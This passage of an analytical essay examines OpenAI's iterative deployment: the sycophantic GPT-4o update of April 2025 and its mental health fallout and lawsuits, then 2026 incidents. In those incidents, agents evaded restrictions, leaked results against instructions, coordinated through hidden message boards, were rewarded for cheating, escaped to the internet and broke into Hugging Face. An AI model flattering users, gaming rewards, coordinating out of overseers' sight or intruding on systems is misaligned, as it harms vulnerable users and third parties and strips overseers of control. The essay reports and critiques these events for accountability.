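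These changes had a better chance of carrying over than the rollback did, because they applied to every later model.

### Whether the repair lasted

The rollback fixed less than it appeared to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned users to a version from late March. Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

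So users had reacted to the sudden increase in flattery between two versions rather than to its overall level. Once that increase was reversed, complaints no longer forced OpenAI to act, although the default model kept a milder form of the flattery for more than three months. OpenAI had run a similar risk with GPT-2, when it judged the largest model partly by how little it added to one already released.

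GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025 and was less validating. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes the April rollback and a training signal to reduce sycophancy. In this case, OpenAI applied what it learned from a deployed model to the design of the next one, as iterative deployment is meant to allow.

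OpenAI then updated GPT-5 on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress and how much better the updated model responded. The company wrote rules for good and bad responses, then checked the model by estimating the rate of bad responses in live traffic, having clinicians grade responses to difficult conversations, and running automated tests on more than 1,000 hard cases in each area.

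| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Drop in bad responses in live traffic | Drop in clinicians' grading | Automated test, share of good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | from 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | from 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | from 50% to 97% |

The live-traffic and automated figures measure the October model against the earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The groups in the second column overlap, and OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to count because they are so rare.

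The improvement is probably real, since all three methods showed one, but its size is much less certain. OpenAI wrote the rules, took the measurements and published the results. It did not publish the rate of bad responses in live traffic, so nobody outside the company can work out how many remained after a 65% drop. The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed, though they used a different baseline, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. None of the methods involved following users to find out whether they were better off.

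In this later test, the earlier GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies (the first figure in the automated column). The cases were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use would have been much higher. But OpenAI had released that model three months after promising in May to let bad behaviour block a launch. Such a promise protects only against behaviour that someone measures. OpenAI had also written in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, and it did not say until October that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

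Outside researchers also found progress. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found significant improvement in how GPT-5 handled simulated crises, though it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Long conversations have remained difficult, and in May 2026 OpenAI still called recognising a risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

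These comparisons concern people in crisis, but a model can handle a crisis well and still flatter everyone else. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3, for everyday sycophancy, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One test described the same dispute from each side to see whether a model would excuse whoever was asking. The researchers ran every prompt through both the ordinary chat window and the interface that software developers use, and found that sycophancy differed between the two. A developer that tests a model through only one interface may therefore misjudge how sycophantic it is in the other, and a launch review may miss the fault.

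Commercial pressure also works against the repair. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The sycophantic update in April had done well on a similar measure. Also in October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by late November customers could choose ChatGPT's personality, including a "friendly" one. Friendliness need not mean sycophancy, but the two are hard to separate. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper whose title reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

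Users' attachment to GPT-4o also delayed its withdrawal. OpenAI kept the model available to paying customers after GPT-5 became the default. According to a statement from Turley that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI began testing a system in September 2025 that switched sensitive conversations to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback, which had taken a day.

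### Whether the failure was contained

Taken alone, the update was a nearly contained failure. It lasted about four days, thousands of people could see what was wrong, and OpenAI had a working replacement. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and at that scale even a brief fault can reach many people who are too vulnerable to dismiss it.

A few weeks later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of harm. He gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. That description fits a chatbot trained on thumbs-up data equally well. The essay also calls society resilient and quick to adapt, which may be true of society as a whole without helping the people harmed first.

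OpenAI did not contain the wider pattern of harm, mainly because it was slow to notice it. In March 2025, before the update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI had learned from GPT-3 that unexpected abuse could be more common than the abuse it expected, but it had still not looked for users whom the product itself might be harming.

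Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their reporting establishes that the crises happened, but in most cases not what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's own figures imply that 560,000 people, or 0.07% of about 800 million weekly users, show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, but any population that large includes many people who are ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

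The courts may settle some of these questions about cause. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together 12 suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs' petition covers eight of the suits. Five of those eight concern deaths, including those of two boys aged 16 and 17. The petition alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, partly through heightened sycophancy, and released it without reasonable testing.

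The petition ties all eight cases to GPT-4o and to harms "in or after April 2025", but it does not attribute them to the update of 25 April. At least one death came before the update. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died on 11 April. If the allegations in his case are true, the serious failure was already under way when users started posting jokes about cereal cafes, and withdrawing the update did not end it.

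The litigation has grown, but its recent steps have been procedural. In August 2026 a judge approved the lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to halt the suit, but this does not mean a court has accepted the allegation.

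*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, but they also present sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency. The decision to launch the April 2025 update gives the manipulation claim some support, since the update did well on a measure of how often people returned. The decision is also consistent with carelessness, because OpenAI withdrew the update once it understood what it had released.

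### Who bears the cost

In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as reported in TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening because of AI* (2026). He expected bad things to happen "as society figures out the resilience", but he did not accept "the really catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside him in 2023, paraphrased the message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

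Altman's exclusion of catastrophe addresses ruin, but not who should suffer the smaller harms. As with Taleb's restaurants, later users and the company can gain from a failure that injures someone else. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that some effects of a new technology become known only once people use it, so introducing it is a kind of social experiment and should meet conditions adapted from research ethics. For example, the people exposed should know about the experiment and be able to withdraw, and vulnerable people should have extra protection. Asking everyone affected for consent is often impractical, so he also looks to approval by democratic bodies.

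The April update did badly by these standards. Altman announced it on social media as an improvement in "intelligence and personality", and OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had said too little about what had changed. Users could stop using ChatGPT, but they had not agreed to test a new personality and had no warning of what to look for. The option to quit is also a weak safeguard against sycophancy, since the people most affected may enjoy it.

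The best reply is that withholding AI also harms people, and they did not consent either. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Altman saying that he would not give up AI's benefits in return for a guarantee against hacks, scams and misuse. He expects people to do far more good than bad with it. Someone in distress at night may have nobody else to ask, and a good answer may lead that person to a doctor. People harmed by a release can sometimes be found and can sue, but nobody can identify the people a withheld system would have helped.

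This reply works better for chatbots in general than for the April update. If OpenAI had held the update back, users would still have had ChatGPT and would have missed only some improvements for a few weeks. In that time OpenAI could have tested the new version on informed volunteers, as it later proposed to do. The test would not have caught every problem, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and a trial that excludes vulnerable people for their own protection may miss what harms them. But by October more than 170 clinicians were helping OpenAI write and grade responses to people in crisis, and it could have asked them to do this before April.

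## The agent incidents of 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published its clearest example of iterative deployment working as intended, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company had given staff limited, monitored use of an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it, and OpenAI's tests had not revealed the change. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and improved its monitoring. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

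This is good evidence that actual use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI also reported that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is a modest form of carry-over from tests to use. The evidence that the repair as a whole worked is weaker. OpenAI checked it by re-running a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. However, it gave no rates, and re-running known failures can't show how the safeguards handle new ones.

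One of the failures was also hard to reverse. The model published a result on a public benchmark even though staff had told it to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back a more dangerous result either.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing, but complained that it had mostly learned to catch the model's attempts and had not removed its tendency to make them. He argued that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that a developer that keeps patching symptoms is sitting on "a time bomb". Catching attempts works only until a more capable model makes one that goes undetected.

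### The Hugging Face intrusion

On the day this account appeared, OpenAI's security staff found evidence linking the company's agents to a break-in elsewhere. During internal cybersecurity tests that month, agents running on OpenAI models had communicated with one another without permission, reached the internet, and broken into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report, which gives dates for the earlier signs.

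| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity at around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
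| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashed a shared internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and began exchanging messages again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None; Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the intrusion |

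In early July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew of, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages. The agents found other weaknesses about a day later.

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had worked out that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Noticing a failure helps little if the news never reaches someone who will stop the test. OpenAI concluded that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It also estimated that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the alert of 27 June had come two weeks before the breach. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep blamed the people who lowered the guardrails and kept the tests running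 after the warning signs appeared, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*.

Not fixing the small failures may have made the large one more likely. In some of OpenAI's training tasks, agents earned rewards after cheating or using prohibited tools, which reinforced the behaviour. Both this behaviour and serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion.

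The intrusion had a fairly specific trigger in the tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. OpenAI is acting on this finding by expanding the training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken, but it warned that future incidents may not resemble this one.

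### Whether both accounts concern the same model

OpenAI has not said that the model it described as repaired on 20 July was the one that had just broken into Hugging Face. Both models were internal, and OpenAI had trained both for persistence. In its August account, OpenAI calls the main model in the intrusion "Internal Model 1" and does not link it to the Erdős result. The dates make a match somewhat less likely, because Internal Model 1 came out of training runs that began in May and June, and OpenAI had announced the Erdős result by about 20 May. The two models could still be closely related.

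If both incidents involved the same model, OpenAI's fix covered its use by staff but not in tests. If the models were different, what OpenAI learned from one persistent model did not protect it from another. OpenAI acknowledged that it was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the intrusion began. So lessons have to carry over between parts of a company as well as between models.

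### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let in three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company, took no payment and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

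These findings are strong evidence about what the agents did, but they don't show whether OpenAI learned from it, because the events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The account of the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it is complete. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would be able to search a model's training data and, ideally, remove parts of it to see how the model's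 behaviour changes. That would help with carry-over, because a developer that knows only what an agent did has to guess whether the next model will have the same reason to do it.

### Failures before any release

All of these failures happened during internal use or testing. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on the internal model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public by the time of the August reports, but the versions in the test had fewer safeguards than the public one.

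This weakens the case for public release as a source of lessons. A small group of staff found failures that the tests had missed, without exposing millions of users to them. OpenAI counts such internal use as iterative deployment, which is a broad but acceptable use of the term. But this evidence supports giving access in stages, and does little to show that the public should be among the early users.

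The intrusion is also evidence that a model can do significant harm before its developer releases it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's testing, and most of the agents that broke into its systems ran on a model its own staff could not have used. A safety review just before public release, like the one Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023, would have come too late. At the same hearing, Altman warned against building a very powerful system in secret, and that warning looks better now, because keeping the model private did not contain it. But releasing models gradually, as he recommended instead, would not have protected Hugging Face either. If the danger begins during training and testing, developers need to do those gradually too, and the public can learn from them only if the company reports what happened.

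### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and responded on a larger scale than it had to the sycophantic update of 2025. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It plans to isolate research systems more strongly, widen monitoring, do more alignment training, and set clearer rules about who must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

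Separately from the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safeguards to capabilities, already committed the company to pause development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the intrusion, though the intrusion had underscored their urgency.

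The safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

The details suggest that OpenAI had learned to notice incidents much faster but could not yet stop them reliably. In July it took 11 days to notice that agents had regained internet access. In September it took 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), a trade press report. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. In the most severe cases, OpenAI's August rules give staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

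The known harm in September was also much smaller than in July, as one would hope after a repair, but there may have been harm that is not yet known. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and Kahn reports that OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That expectation is realistic, but it is reassuring only if the failures that prompt future pauses remain small enough to recover from.

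### Other disclosures and the duty to report

Many of the incidents that came to light after July had happened earlier. OpenAI acknowledged dozens more, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and leaks of private images from ChatGPT users. Kahn notes that until the September escape, OpenAI had reported no such activity occurring after 20 July. The earlier incidents show that the problem was wider than OpenAI had first disclosed, but not that its repairs failed.

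The same caution applies to other developers. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes in their own testing by 10 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had since confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests. Axios does not date the events at Anthropic and Meta, so they aren't evidence that either company ignored a lesson from OpenAI. Mowshowitz mentioned one escape by an Anthropic model in his discussion of the 20 July account, before OpenAI had disclosed its part in the intrusion. Testers had told that model to try to escape.

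Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic had paused some training too, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

One company's accident can protect another only if the first company discloses it. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to coordinate. OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks and confirmed the incident only after outside researchers had published it, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, inferred from visits to the wiki by OpenAI's computers that the company had known before the Hugging Face intrusion. If he is right, OpenAI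 missed another sign, which was useful because the agents had been doing harmless web searches rather than cybersecurity tests. He argued that developers should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such events.

The law requires less than that. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that injured nobody could fall outside both definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has signed the accompanying code of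 practice, but the code's deadlines do not cover an event like the wiki incident, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI has since filled part of the gap voluntarily. In mid-September it published reports on six more incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also began introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The new process addresses the failure of late May, when one team's observation did not reach the people who needed it.

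### Safeguards before the next threshold

The proposal Altman and Brockman published on 30 November would require AI developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

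OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the words that actually come next a typical probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. The July intrusion is a reason to doubt that perplexity is enough. Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Such training can make a model much more dangerous without improving its perplexity.

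One can read the proposal as OpenAI starting to act on its 2023 promise to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. Developers would have to show that a step was safe instead of finding out by taking it. The 2023 essay was mainly about the pace of release, but OpenAI had also begun to pause training, and the company said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

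The evidence so far better supports reading the proposal as a refinement of the same strategy. OpenAI still intends to advance in steps and relax the limits as evidence comes in. Before the intrusion, its Preparedness Framework already provided for a pause, and the 2023 essay anticipated that developers might need to slow down together. In the account of 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It has not said that the balance has shifted. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

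The difference would matter in practice if a threshold stopped a model that had not yet caused an incident. Astra is the closest case, since OpenAI held back much of its work on the model because of its possible capabilities and said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the evidence is mixed, because a related model had taken part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences when it made the decision.
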